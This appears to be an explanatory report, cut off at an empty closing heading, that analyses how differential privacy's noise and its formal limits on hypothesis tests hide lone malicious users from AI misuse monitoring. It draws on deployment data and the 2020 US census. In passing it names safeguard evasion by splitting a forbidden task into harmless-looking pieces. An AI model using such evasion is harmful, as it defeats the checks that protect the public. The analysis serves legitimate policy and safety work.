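# Why differential privacy hides the rare events that catastrophic-risk monitoring looks for

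## What differential privacy promises and what catastrophic-risk monitoring looks for

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one contributor's data changes the probability of any published statistical result by at most a set factor, so a reader of the result cannot tell with confidence whether that contributor was included. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed it, according to NIST, the American standards institute. Catastrophic-risk monitoring in AI means watching how people use AI systems for signs that somebody is preparing a mass-casualty attack or a very large cyberattack. The threat may come from a lone actor (one person or very few), whom a DP release protects exactly as it protects everyone else.

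Suppose an AI provider with 10 million accounts publishes a weekly table in which each cell gives the number of accounts that mainly made one type of request. One account belongs to a person working towards a mass-casualty attack. If that person's questions fall into a broad cell, such as laboratory methods in microbiology, the published count is 41,207 instead of 41,206. Outsiders don't know what the count would have been without that account, so aggregation hides it even when the counts are exact and no privacy noise has been added.

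Suppose instead that the provider keeps a much narrower cell, for requests that almost nobody has an innocent reason to make, and that the usual count there is 0. The exact table now shows 1. A reader can see that somebody made such a request, though not who, and can call the provider. Under DP, the provider first adds random noise to every cell, so the published figure might be 1.3 or −0.8 whether or not the account exists, and here it is the noise that hides the account. In all these cases, the provider still has the person's messages on its own servers if it keeps its logs.

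### The guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours if one of them equals the other plus the data of a single contributor. In the example they are the week's records with the dangerous account and the same records without it. A mechanism M is a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into something to publish. It satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

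Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Google system for summarising chatbot conversations, uses the definition in this form. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, about 2.72 at ε = 1 and about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a small extra probability by which the guarantee may fail. The inequality holds in both directions, since either dataset can be x.

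S can be any set of outputs, including "every table that would make an analyst raise the alarm", so the inequality also limits how well anyone can detect the account from the table. The guarantee holds even against an analyst who already knows every other contributor's data. It also makes no exception for unusual people. In *Why not differential privacy?*, the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted describes DP as a worst-case property that gives all individuals the same protection.

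The amount of noise required depends on the statistic's sensitivity, the largest total change that one contributor can cause in it. If each account adds 1 to at most one cell, the table has a sensitivity of 1, however many cells there are. If an account could add 1 to each of twenty cells, the sensitivity would be 20.

The standard recipe for counts is the Laplace mechanism. It adds to each cell an independent random number Y from the Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially on both sides:

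density of Y at y = (1/2λ) · exp(−|y|/λ), with λ = sensitivity/ε

One account changes the true count by at most 1 (the sensitivity), and a shift of 1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/λ) = e^ε, which proves the guarantee for a single count. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and is more than 1 away from zero in 37 percent of draws. A published count of 1.3 in the narrow cell is then e (about 2.72) times as probable with the dangerous account as without it.

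The size of the noise does not depend on how many accounts the provider has. An error of one or two is negligible when the count is 41,207, but when the count is 1, the error is at least as large as the count the reader is trying to see.

Two further properties of DP matter for monitoring. Under post-processing, anything computed from a DP output without going back to the data satisfies the same guarantee, so no anomaly detector run on the published table can recover the lone actor. The second property is composition. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a provider makes several releases about the same people, their ε values add up. For an account that appears all year in a weekly table at ε = 1, the total is ε = 52, which is hardly a guarantee (more careful accounting for relaxed versions of DP gives somewhat lower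 totals). An actor who persists for months may therefore slowly become visible in the series, unless the provider fixes one budget for the whole period, which makes every table noisier.

### Where the definition came from

DP was developed in response to successful attacks on data that its owners had thought anonymous. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney re-identified medical records without names by linking them to a public voter list. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, credit her with helping to revive computer scientists' interest in the problem. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that publishing only totals does not prevent such attacks. An attacker can rebuild nearly the whole database by asking for counts in any subsets of the records they choose, if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number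 of records. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, including Nissim, proposed a definition they called ε-indistinguishability and the Laplace recipe for meeting it. Michael Schroeder suggested the present name a little later.

DP's guarantee is relative, and Dwork and Naor explain why it has to be. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that readers of a statistical database should learn nothing about an individual that they could not have learned without it. No useful database can meet that standard. Suppose a reader already knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The reader can then work out her height from a table of average heights, even if she was never in the data. DP does not prevent that kind of inference. It limits only what a reader can learn because her record was included. A regulator can therefore learn a lot from a DP release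 about dangerous use in general (how common it is, in which languages, how fast it grows) but almost nothing about whether one particular account was part of it.

### Who holds the raw data

The 2006 definition assumes a trusted server that holds the data and adds noise to what it releases, an arrangement called central DP. In local DP, each user's device randomises the data before sending it, so no one else ever holds the raw version. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains that this makes the results less accurate.

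Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows how much accuracy local DP loses. Each person holds a secret yes or no, reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1, 73 percent of answers are true. The analyst can correct for the known rate of false answers and estimate the total, but with 10 million people the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3,000, compared with 1.41 for the central mechanism. Under local DP, a cell would have to gain several thousand accounts before a reader could be sure the increase was real.

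Local DP suits telemetry from browsers and phones, where engineers have deployed it. It suits a hosted chatbot poorly because the provider has to read a question to answer it. Central DP is the realistic option for such systems, and its guarantee limits what readers of a release can learn, but not what the holder of the raw data can see. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only to the final set of summaries. Slides for NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list stolen data as a separate hazard, since DP does not necessarily protect data at rest. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, traces DP to a setting where privacy is hard even after the data's owner has solved every problem of access control.

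DP therefore hides a lone actor from a regulator, an outside researcher or a member of the public who sees only the weekly table, but not from the provider's own abuse team if that team can open the logs. Whether the team finds the actor then depends on whether it opens the logs and how well it searches them, not on DP.

### Three monitoring tasks

Monitoring AI use for catastrophic risk has at least three goals: to measure trends, to notice new methods, and to find the one actor who matters. DP affects these tasks very differently. To see how, we can ask, as Ted proposes in *Is differential privacy the right fit for your problem?*, whether a small change in the original data could lead to a completely different decision.

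The noise that differential privacy (DP) adds usually wouldn't change a decision based on a trend. Suppose the number of accounts asking for help with software exploits rises from 40,000 one week to 46,000 the next. At ε = 1, the noise in the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of 2. A regulator would make the same decision whether it saw a rise of 6,000 or 5,997. Ted lists usage metrics for a service with many users as a good fit for DP. The noise can matter more for trends within small populations, and Nanayakkara and Hullman (2025), writing for policymakers, warn that DP may distort statistics about small subgroups.

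Finding one actor fails the test because removing a single account from the data changes the right decision from "investigate" to "do nothing". Ted gives the search for outlier individuals as a case that conflicts with the basic aim of DP. Better engineering would not remove the conflict, because a release that let readers reliably spot the lone actor would not be private at any small ε. DP hides even an exact count of 1, which would show that such an actor exists without naming them.

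How hard it is to notice a new method depends on how many people use it. Suppose someone works out how to split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. While only one account does this, noticing the method is the same problem as finding the actor. Once the method has spread through a forum and 5,000 accounts are trying it, noticing it is like noticing a trend, provided that the release can create a cell that nobody listed in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system for summarising conversations, built without DP and designed in part to find such "unknown unknowns". Noticing a method late is still useful for spam or fraud, but a method for making a weapon may need to work only once, so it may have to be noticed in the weeks when only one person is using it.

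### Aggregates or identities

Aggregate telemetry consists of statistics or summaries about the use of an AI system, released without individual records. A major reason to look for a lone actor in this data is that the main alternative, traceable identity, makes many people uneasy.

The case for identity is strong, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own across tools and services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a principle of traceable identity, under which agents should carry unique, verifiable identifiers so that others can check whom they are dealing with, attribute an action afterwards, and intervene when something goes wrong. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, argues that once agents operate in swarms, it must be possible to trace them and their actions back to specific humans. Some vendors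 already sell systems that do this. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an industry baseline of "no anonymous agents", under which a control system registers every agent and binds it to a verified person or organisation. But the technology is young, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to judge whether such schemes would work at scale.

But monitoring also puts privacy at risk. The records that make an audit possible also allow tracking across services, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that this would produce behavioural profiles. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the problem that surveillance may begin as protection for users, and somebody else with access to the same data may then use it for another purpose. Direct government monitoring of AI use conflicts with users' expectation of privacy,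 and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) concludes that governments will need either data that users donate or privacy-preserving anonymisation and analysis. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders early access to powerful models, names DP among the technologies that could ease the trade-off between monitoring those defenders and respecting their privacy.

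None of these works argues that DP statistics should replace identity, but it is easy to infer that if governments mainly need to know what is going on, statistics without names would be enough. This is quite reasonable for trends. For a lone actor, replacing an identity scheme with DP statistics loses more than the person's name, because a DP table cannot reliably show whether there is such a person at all.

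Aggregate statistics and agent identifiers can also be used together. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests computing summary statistics from agent identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an identity can be linked to an agent without being made public. A provider could keep that link private, publish only DP statistics, and use the link when it has a reason to, though the reason would have to come from something other than the published statistics.

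### A reference setting

To compare the mechanisms, this report uses a reference setting of 10 million accounts, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8. Each account is one contributor and adds to at most one cell of a release, so the sensitivity is 1 and Laplace noise has a scale of 1.

Dwork and colleagues call ε a parameter "chosen by policy", and 1 is a round value at which the guarantee is still meaningful. The choice of δ has a firmer basis. A mechanism that published each account's full record with probability δ would formally satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0. It would expose ten accounts per release on average at δ = 10^-6, and 0.1 at 10^-8. δ therefore has to stay well below one divided by the number of contributors. Adding Laplace noise to a fixed list of cells requires no δ, but mechanisms that select which cells to publish generally do need one.

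The last number is the false-alarm rate, α. When a reader tests a release for a dangerous actor, α is the probability that the test reports one when none is present, and the test's power is the probability that it reports one who is present. The reference value of α is 0.1 percent, which means about one false alarm every 19 years for a single cell in a weekly table and about one a week for a table with a thousand such cells.

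## How far a private release can reveal one person's presence

A reader who looks for a lone actor in a published table has to decide whether the actor's account is in the data. This is a hypothesis test, and the definition of DP limits how good any such test can be. Wasserman and Zhou derived the limit for δ = 0 in *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008). Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath extended it to any δ in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) and proved the converse, that a mechanism which holds every test to this limit is differentially private. The DP guarantee is therefore equivalent to a limit on how well anyone can detect a single contributor.

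### The limit on any test

Let x be the week's records without the dangerous account, and x′ the same records with it. A test is a rule that raises an alarm for some published tables and not for others. If S is the set of tables that raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate is α = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] and the power is Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]. The definition of DP then gives

power ≤ e^ε · α + δ

The definition applies equally to the tables that raise no alarm. Their total probability is 1 − α without the actor and 1 − power with the actor, so 1 − α ≤ e^ε · (1 − power) + δ. Rearranged, this is

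power ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α − δ)

Both inequalities hold at once, so the power is at most the smaller of the two right-hand sides:

power ≤ min( e^ε · α + δ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α − δ) )

The table below shows the results for δ = 0 (the reference value of 10^-8 would give the same figures). The last column covers the case where the false-alarm rate equals the rate of missed actors. Setting α = 1 − power in the inequalities shows that this shared rate must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε).

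| ε | Highest possible power at α = 0.1% | Lowest possible error rate if both are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.67% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At ε = 1, a weekly test of one cell raises the alarm about once in 7 years if the actor is present every week, compared with once in 19 years if there is no actor. The reader can catch more actors by accepting more false alarms, but 80 percent power at ε = 1 requires false alarms in at least 46 percent of the weeks when no actor is present.

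Randomised response reveals as much about one person as the definition allows. At ε = 1, a reader who takes each reported answer as true will be wrong 27 percent of the time, which is the limit in the last column.

Applying the same formula, *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) concludes that DP cannot give strong privacy once ε reaches 5, because an attacker choosing between two candidate values for a victim's data may almost never be wrong. But at ε = 5, a monitor who can tolerate only 0.1 percent false alarms misses at least 85 percent of lone actors. An error rate of 0.67 percent is good enough for the attacker, who already has a target. The monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate because they repeat the test every week on cells that almost never contain anyone to find. Raising ε therefore weakens everyone's privacy well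 before it makes the monitor's test useful.

### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

The inequalities limit every detector, even a machine-learning model trained on years of tables, because the tables on which a detector raises the alarm form one of the sets S that the definition covers. If the detector also makes random choices, its false-alarm rate and power are averages over several such sets, and the averages obey the same inequalities.

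This is the post-processing property applied to tests. Processing a release can remove information about the actor but cannot add any. Kairouz and colleagues state this as a data processing inequality, which says that a reader who can achieve a pair of error rates from a processed version of a release can also achieve it from the release itself.

For the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1, a very simple test reaches the limit. If a cell is empty except, possibly, for the actor, the reader can raise the alarm when the published count is above 6.2. The noise alone exceeds 6.2 with a probability of 0.1 percent. When the actor is present, the count exceeds 6.2 with a probability of 0.27 percent, which is the maximum in the table, so a more sophisticated detector could not do better.

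The limit applies even to a reader who knows every other account's data, and real readers know less and will usually do worse. Before the release, the provider can bring a test closer to the limit, but not past it, by designing narrower cells or sorting requests more accurately, so that the actor lands in an empty cell instead of a busy one.

Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". They designed private queries that count outliers or locate the parts of the data with many of them, instead of reporting the outliers themselves.

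### What a reader may believe afterwards

An investigator may care less about error rates than about how strongly to suspect that the actor exists. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after seeing the table = odds before × (probability of this table with the actor ÷ probability of this table without the actor)

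When δ = 0, DP keeps the last ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The odds that the actor is present can therefore rise by at most a factor of e^ε, or 2.72 at ε = 1. At that setting, a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 becomes at most about 1 in 370, and a suspicion of 10 percent becomes at most 23 percent. The investigator would have to be 77 percent sure before seeing the table to be 90 percent sure afterward. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) applies this reading in reverse, so that a data holder can set the privacy parameters from a limit on how far an attacker's belief that one person is included may grow.

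With Laplace noise, a large published count is no stronger evidence that the account is present than any other count above 1. In the otherwise empty cell, a published count of 9 is e times as probable with the one account as without it, and so is a count of 1.3. As the count rises above 1, both probabilities shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays at e.

The lower end of the range also matters for monitoring, because it limits how far an apparently clean table can reduce suspicion. At ε = 1, no table can lower an investigator's suspicion from 10 percent to less than 3.9 percent. A regulator who sees no sign of dangerous use in a DP release can infer that probably not many people are doing it, but learns very little about whether one person is.

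But as with the Lithuanian woman's height, the factor e^ε does not limit what readers learn from other people's records. Suppose 5,000 accounts start using a new way around a model's safeguards, and the table shows the increase. A regulator who thinks a dangerous individual is much more likely to be active once such a method circulates may reasonably raise their estimate of that probability tenfold. They would have done the same if that person had not used the model.

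Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) make the distinction precise in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, written to explain the protection of the 2020 US census. They compare two worlds. In one, the person's true record goes into the release, and in the other, the data collector first replaces it with a fixed, different record. The guarantee limits how much a reader's conclusions about the person can differ between the two. DP telemetry can therefore provide circumstantial evidence about a lone actor only when other people's behaviour is connected with the actor's.

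A positive δ loosens the Bayesian limit slightly. It caps the probability of an output that could occur only if the person were present, and that would therefore prove their presence. In the reference setting, that probability is at most one in 100 million. Kifer and colleagues warn that δ is often mistaken for the probability that the odds move by more than a factor of e^ε. That probability can be larger than δ.

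### Several contributors, or several weeks

Dangerous projects sometimes involve more than one person. DP protects groups as well as individuals, but less strongly as they grow. To get from the records without a group of k contributors to the records with all of them, one can add the contributors one at a time. Each step changes the probability of any set of tables by a factor of at most e^ε, so all k steps together change it by at most e^(kε). The test for the whole group obeys the same limit as before with kε in place of ε. (The δ term grows as well, but for seven contributors in the reference setting it is still below one in 100,000.)

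At α = 0.1 percent, a test can reach 80 percent power only if kε is at least 6.7. That requires at least 67 contributors at ε = 0.1, seven at ε = 1, and three at ε = 3. With six contributors at ε = 1, power is at most 40 percent. Three plotters at ε = 1 are as well hidden as one person at ε = 3, and even the best test detects them only 2 percent of the time.

Under any mechanism, at least seven contributors are needed for the test to detect them 80 percent of the time, and some mechanisms can need more. With Laplace noise, if all seven fall into one otherwise empty cell, the test detects them 77 percent of the time, and eight are needed to pass 80 percent. When each contributor is an account, one person may own all eight.

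A single actor who keeps appearing in new releases becomes easier to find in a similar way, though more slowly than the sum of the ε values suggests. The noise sometimes points the wrong way, and the evidence from different weeks then cancels out. Seven weekly tables at ε = 1 therefore fall short of the 80 percent power that their total, ε = 7, would seem to allow. Kifer and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with two randomised answers to the same question. At ε = 1, the answers contradict each other 39 percent of the time, and the reader's odds are then back where they started.

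Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how much a series of releases can reveal in the worst case. For weekly tables at ε = 1, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent across the series, their theorem implies that no test can reach 80 percent power until the actor has been present for 17 weeks. Some preparations for an attack take longer than that, so monitoring could detect them, but only if the provider starts a fresh privacy budget every week and the actor falls in a revealing cell each time. Every other regular user also loses protection over those 17 weeks.

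### Deployments with a large ε

The main objection to the argument so far is that it depends on ε being small, and in practice ε often isn't. Researchers have recommended values around 1, according to NIST, but there is no consensus, and deployments have gone higher. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reviews 140 documents, 42 of which describe systems in use. The median ε was 0.1 in academic work, 2.7 in commercial deployments, and 5.8 in government and non-profit deployments. At α = 0.1 percent, these medians limit power to 0.11, 1.5, and 33 percent, respectively. Eight of the 32 commercial deployments had no stated reason for their choice of ε.

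Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines maintains a public list of deployments and their parameters, *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. The table below contains seven entries from it, along with the highest power that each ε would permit at α = 0.1 percent. A "user-day" guarantee covers what one user does in one day.

| Deployment | ε | Protected unit | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
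| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | user | 0.12% |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | user-day | 0.21% |
| Google Shopping, product page views | 1 | user-day | 0.27% |
| Google, COVID-19 mobility reports | 2.64 | user-day | 1.4% |
| Apple, emoji suggestions (local DP) | 4 | user-day | 5.5% |
| US Census Bureau, OnTheMap | 8.6 | person | 99.98% |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics for marketers | 34.9 | user-month, per analyst | practically 100% |

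The rows are hard to compare. Desfontaines warns that simple comparisons are nearly meaningless when the protected units differ, and a low ε per day can add up to weak protection over a month. A total can also cover many separate statistics. LinkedIn's 34.9 is the cap on the total ε of all the queries one analyst may send in a month. Each query has an ε of 0.15 and by itself permits a power of only 0.12 percent. More systematic records are on the way. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a public registry that has 21 deployments in its prototype and that NIST has proposed to host.

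The objection is right that a large ε can expose a lone actor. At ε = 8, the limit on the test's power is 99.97 percent, which hardly restricts it. The standard mechanism comes fairly close to that limit. Laplace noise at ε = 8 has a standard deviation of only 0.18, and the released count for an empty cell exceeds 0.78 only 0.1 percent of the time. A reader who raises an alarm whenever the count exceeds 0.78 finds a lone contributor about 92 percent of the time. The provider could truthfully describe this table as differentially private, yet it would show the one account in the narrow cell almost as clearly as an exact count.

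Defenders of large ε values reply that people are safer in practice than the mathematics suggests. NIST noted that no deployment it knew of had yet been successfully attacked, despite the large values in use. Desfontaines, in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, explains that ε is an upper bound on the risk from an attacker who knows everything about everyone else, and that this bound is often pessimistic for complicated procedures such as training a model. Researchers can measure the gap by running attacks themselves, which *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes as privacy auditing. These attacks give a lower bound on the true privacy loss, which researchers can compare with the theoretical upper bound.

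This defence is reasonable for the systems it covers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to find lone actors while protecting everybody else. If a complicated release at ε = 8 protects people well in practice, that is because readers can't pick out any single contributor, including a dangerous one. Once a release is simple enough for readers to pick that person out, the actual privacy loss is no longer reassuringly smaller than the calculated loss. Desfontaines notes that the calculated loss is exact for a single table of counts, and a table with a narrow cell for dangerous requests is a release of this kind.

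Other people are then exposed too, because DP gives every contributor the same guarantee. Suppose the weekly table also has a cell for questions about leaving a violent partner, broken down by language and region, and one week it contains a single account. At ε = 8, anyone who reads the table can detect that account with the same 92 percent power. A reader who already suspects a particular person of asking can come close to confirming it from the table. Desfontaines gives an example with ε = 7 in which a suspicion of 10 percent can rise above 99 percent, and an abusive partner may well start with more than 10 percent.

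A provider could instead use ε = 8 only for the cells that matter to security and keep ε = 1 for the rest. The guarantee for the whole release would still be ε = 8, since any account could fall into one of those cells. The weaker protection would apply to everyone placed in them, including a vaccine researcher whose questions a classifier had mislabeled.

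## What added noise does to small counts

A reader can reach the theoretical limit only by watching a single cell and knowing who else is in it. A regulator has to watch thousands of cells, most of which contain innocent people. Starting with one empty cell and adding these complications one at a time shows how much of the difficulty comes from the noise.

### One otherwise empty cell

As before, the reader of an otherwise empty cell raises the alarm when the published count exceeds 6.2. The Laplace noise exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−t), and setting that probability to 0.1 percent gives t = ln 500, or about 6.2.

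If the cell contains k accounts, the published count is k plus the noise. The power is then ½e^(−(6.2 − k)) when k is below 6.2, and 1 − ½e^(−(k − 6.2)) when k is above 6.2.

| Accounts in the cell | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 | 77% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% |

Power passes 80 percent at eight accounts. Without the noise, one account would be enough.

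The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so its relative error (the error divided by the true count) is 0.014 percent for a count of 10,000 and 141 percent for a count of 1. Statisticians generally want relative accuracy to rise with the size of the population measured, and *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) treats this as a quality standard for official statistics. But someone looking for a lone actor needs high relative accuracy at a count of 1, where it is lowest.

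### More cells, and more entries per account

A useful table of AI requests might have 10,000 cells. With the threshold at 6.2, noise alone would set off about ten alarms per release. If the reader can follow up only one false alarm per release, each cell's false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 10,000, which raises the threshold to ln 5,000, or about 8.5. Reaching 80 percent power then takes ten accounts in the same cell. A single actor who stays in one cell would set off an alarm about once in 71 years of weekly tables, and by then the reader would have investigated about 3,700 false alarms. A reader who wants at most a 0.1 percent chance of any false alarm in a release needs a threshold of 15.4 and 17 accounts.

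The reference setting also assumes that each account counts in only one cell, although most people ask a chatbot about several things in a week. If an account may count in five cells, the sensitivity is 5, and the noise and the threshold grow fivefold. The noise then has a standard deviation of 7.1, the threshold for a single cell is 31, and the reader needs 36 accounts. With 10,000 cells and one false alarm per release, the threshold is 42.6 and the reader needs 48 accounts. The noise depends on how many cells an account is allowed to enter, so it is just as large for an actor who enters only one.

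The provider can avoid this by keeping the limit of one cell per account, but it then has to choose the cell. If it chooses the account's most common type of request, an actor who sends fifty harmless messages and one dangerous one will be counted under a harmless heading. Choosing the most worrying type would put the actor in the right cell but make the table a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Cells that innocent people also use

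Few cells are always empty, because many dangerous skills have legitimate uses and a classifier may occasionally put a vaccine researcher into the most sensitive category. Suppose innocent accounts arrive independently, so that their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The table below shows how many extra accounts must appear in one cell for a reader to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, with exact counts and with DP noise, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

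| Average number of innocent accounts per week | Extra accounts needed, exact counts | Extra accounts needed, DP counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 400 | about 79 | about 79 |

The advantage of exact counts shrinks quickly as innocent accounts become more common. One innocent account every ten weeks is enough to make a count of 1 unremarkable. At an average of two innocent accounts a week, the ordinary variation has a standard deviation of √2, the same as the noise, and a reader of the exact table needs eight extra accounts to spot anything unusual.

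The last row could be a cell for security researchers who ask how to exploit software flaws. Their number varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 20. To keep false alarms at 0.1 percent, the reader sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average, or about 62 accounts. For 80 percent power, the expected count must be another 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, which takes 79 extra accounts in total. DP noise raises the standard deviation only from 20 to 20.05, so the total is still 79. One dangerous account raises the probability of an alarm from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent in either table. Real usage probably varies more than this, because news of a serious software flaw would lead many researchers to ask about it at once.

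Removing differential privacy would help a monitor only in nearly empty cells, because aggregation already hides a lone actor in cells with high counts. Nearly empty cells may be a small part of the table, but they include the requests that worry a monitor most.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau faced the same problem on a much larger scale. Its 2020 redistricting tables, which states use to draw voting districts, cover about 5.9 million census blocks that could have residents. Each block has 2,016 possible combinations of voting age, race, Hispanic origin and type of residence, which makes nearly 12 billion cells for a population of about 330 million.

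*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the bureau protected these tables. TopDown first takes noisy counts at six levels: the country, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. It then works down from the national level, adjusting the counts so that every cell is a non-negative whole number and each level adds up to the one above. The bureau produced its tables from the resulting file of artificial individual records. The bureau added no noise to a few figures, including each state's total population.

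The total privacy budget was equivalent to an ε of about 18 at δ = 10^-10, large enough by itself to let a reader detect one person almost with certainty. But the bureau divided the budget among the levels, and only 4 percent of the part for people went to blocks, equivalent to an ε of about 3.

The bureau measured the resulting errors by running the final settings on data from the 2010 census.

| Area | Average error in total population |
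|---|---|
| Block with no residents | 2.7 |
| Block with 1 to 9 residents | 3.3 |
| Block with 10 to 99 residents | 4.8 |
| County with up to 1,000 residents | 1.3 |
| County with 10,000 to 99,999 residents | 1.8 |
| County with over 1 million residents | 2.0 |

The average error is about as large as the population in the smallest inhabited blocks, but less than 0.02 percent in counties of at least 10,000 people. At least half of the empty blocks have two or more residents in the noisy counts, and about one in 200 have 17 or more. A reader could not reliably find a lone resident in a supposedly empty block.

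The Census Bureau set its accuracy targets for groups of people. It wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share of an area's population to be within five percentage points of the true share at least 95 percent of the time. The bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* (2021) reported reliable results for block groups with a minimum population of between 550 and 599. Abowd and colleagues report that the final settings lowered that minimum to between 450 and 499.

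The ban on negative counts also introduces a bias. Errors in an empty block can only go upward, and since the totals have to add up, larger blocks lose people on average. A provider that replaced negative counts with zeros in its weekly table would have a similar problem. An empty cell would show 0.5 accounts on average, so 10,000 empty cells would add about 5,000 nonexistent dangerous accounts. The unadjusted noisy counts avoid this bias. The bureau did not publish its own until April 2023, a delay noted in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023). The paper also notes that the bureau had not published measures comparing TopDown's errors with those of its older method, which swapped similar households between blocks.

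Other critics worried about elections. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) tested how well analysts could predict individual voters' race from voter files and privacy-protected census data. Overall accuracy did not fall, but many individual predictions changed, which could affect legal disputes over districts for local offices. Alabama officials sued to block the system, but the case was dropped. Senator Jim Banks later claimed that the noise had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. Historian Steven Ruggles told Talking Points Memo that this was impossible (*How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*). The state totals that determine the number of seats contained no noise.

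The Census Bureau's main reply was that a census has larger errors anyway. Its *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022) reports that the privacy system changes a county's population count by at most about four people in 90 percent of cases. Counting mistakes, such as missed or duplicated residents, can change it by anything from −248 to +230. This is the same argument as for the cell with 400 security researchers, and it is convincing for counties.

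Privacy noise is a substantial part of the total error in census blocks, the smallest areas. The average privacy error there is 4.8 people, while the Census Bureau's two simulations of other census errors averaged 1.5 and 5.4. Abowd and colleagues defend the noise as protection for where people live. The bureau also advised users to combine blocks. Its *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) warns that subtracting one block-level table from another can produce improbable results, such as a block with far too many children for its number of adults.

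In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned noise from its statistics. Under the order, the bureau must prefer coarsening, which means publishing fewer details, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the order highly unusual because it overrides the agencies' technical experts. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data. John Abowd, who led the bureau's adoption of DP when he was its chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

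### Coarser cells

Merging cells before adding noise can help a monitor find several scattered actors. Suppose ten people are preparing attacks by ten different methods, and each falls into a separate, otherwise empty cell. Each cell has a 0.27 percent chance of setting off an alarm. If the provider merges the ten cells first, the true count is 10, and the reader detects it 99 percent of the time. The reader then learns that something is wrong, but not which methods the actors are using.

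Merging cells does not make a lone actor more visible, because one account still adds only 1 to the merged cell. If the merged cell includes innocent users, their ordinary variation makes detection even harder. Merging helps mainly because a table with fewer cells produces fewer false alarms, so the reader can lower the threshold from 8.5 towards 6.2.

The provider must merge the cells before it adds the noise. If a reader adds up 100 noisy cells instead, their errors also add up, and the total has a standard deviation of 14 rather than the 1.4 it would have if the cells were merged first. Abowd and colleagues give an extreme example: if the Census Bureau added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 5.9 million blocks and then summed them, the national total would have a standard deviation of about 2,400. TopDown avoids this by counting each geographic level separately.

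Coarsening the data without adding noise, as the 2026 order requires, would still hide the lone actor, who would be one of many people in a cell with an exact count. Suppressing small counts would be worse for a monitor because it removes the cells where a single account could stand out.

### Longer periods

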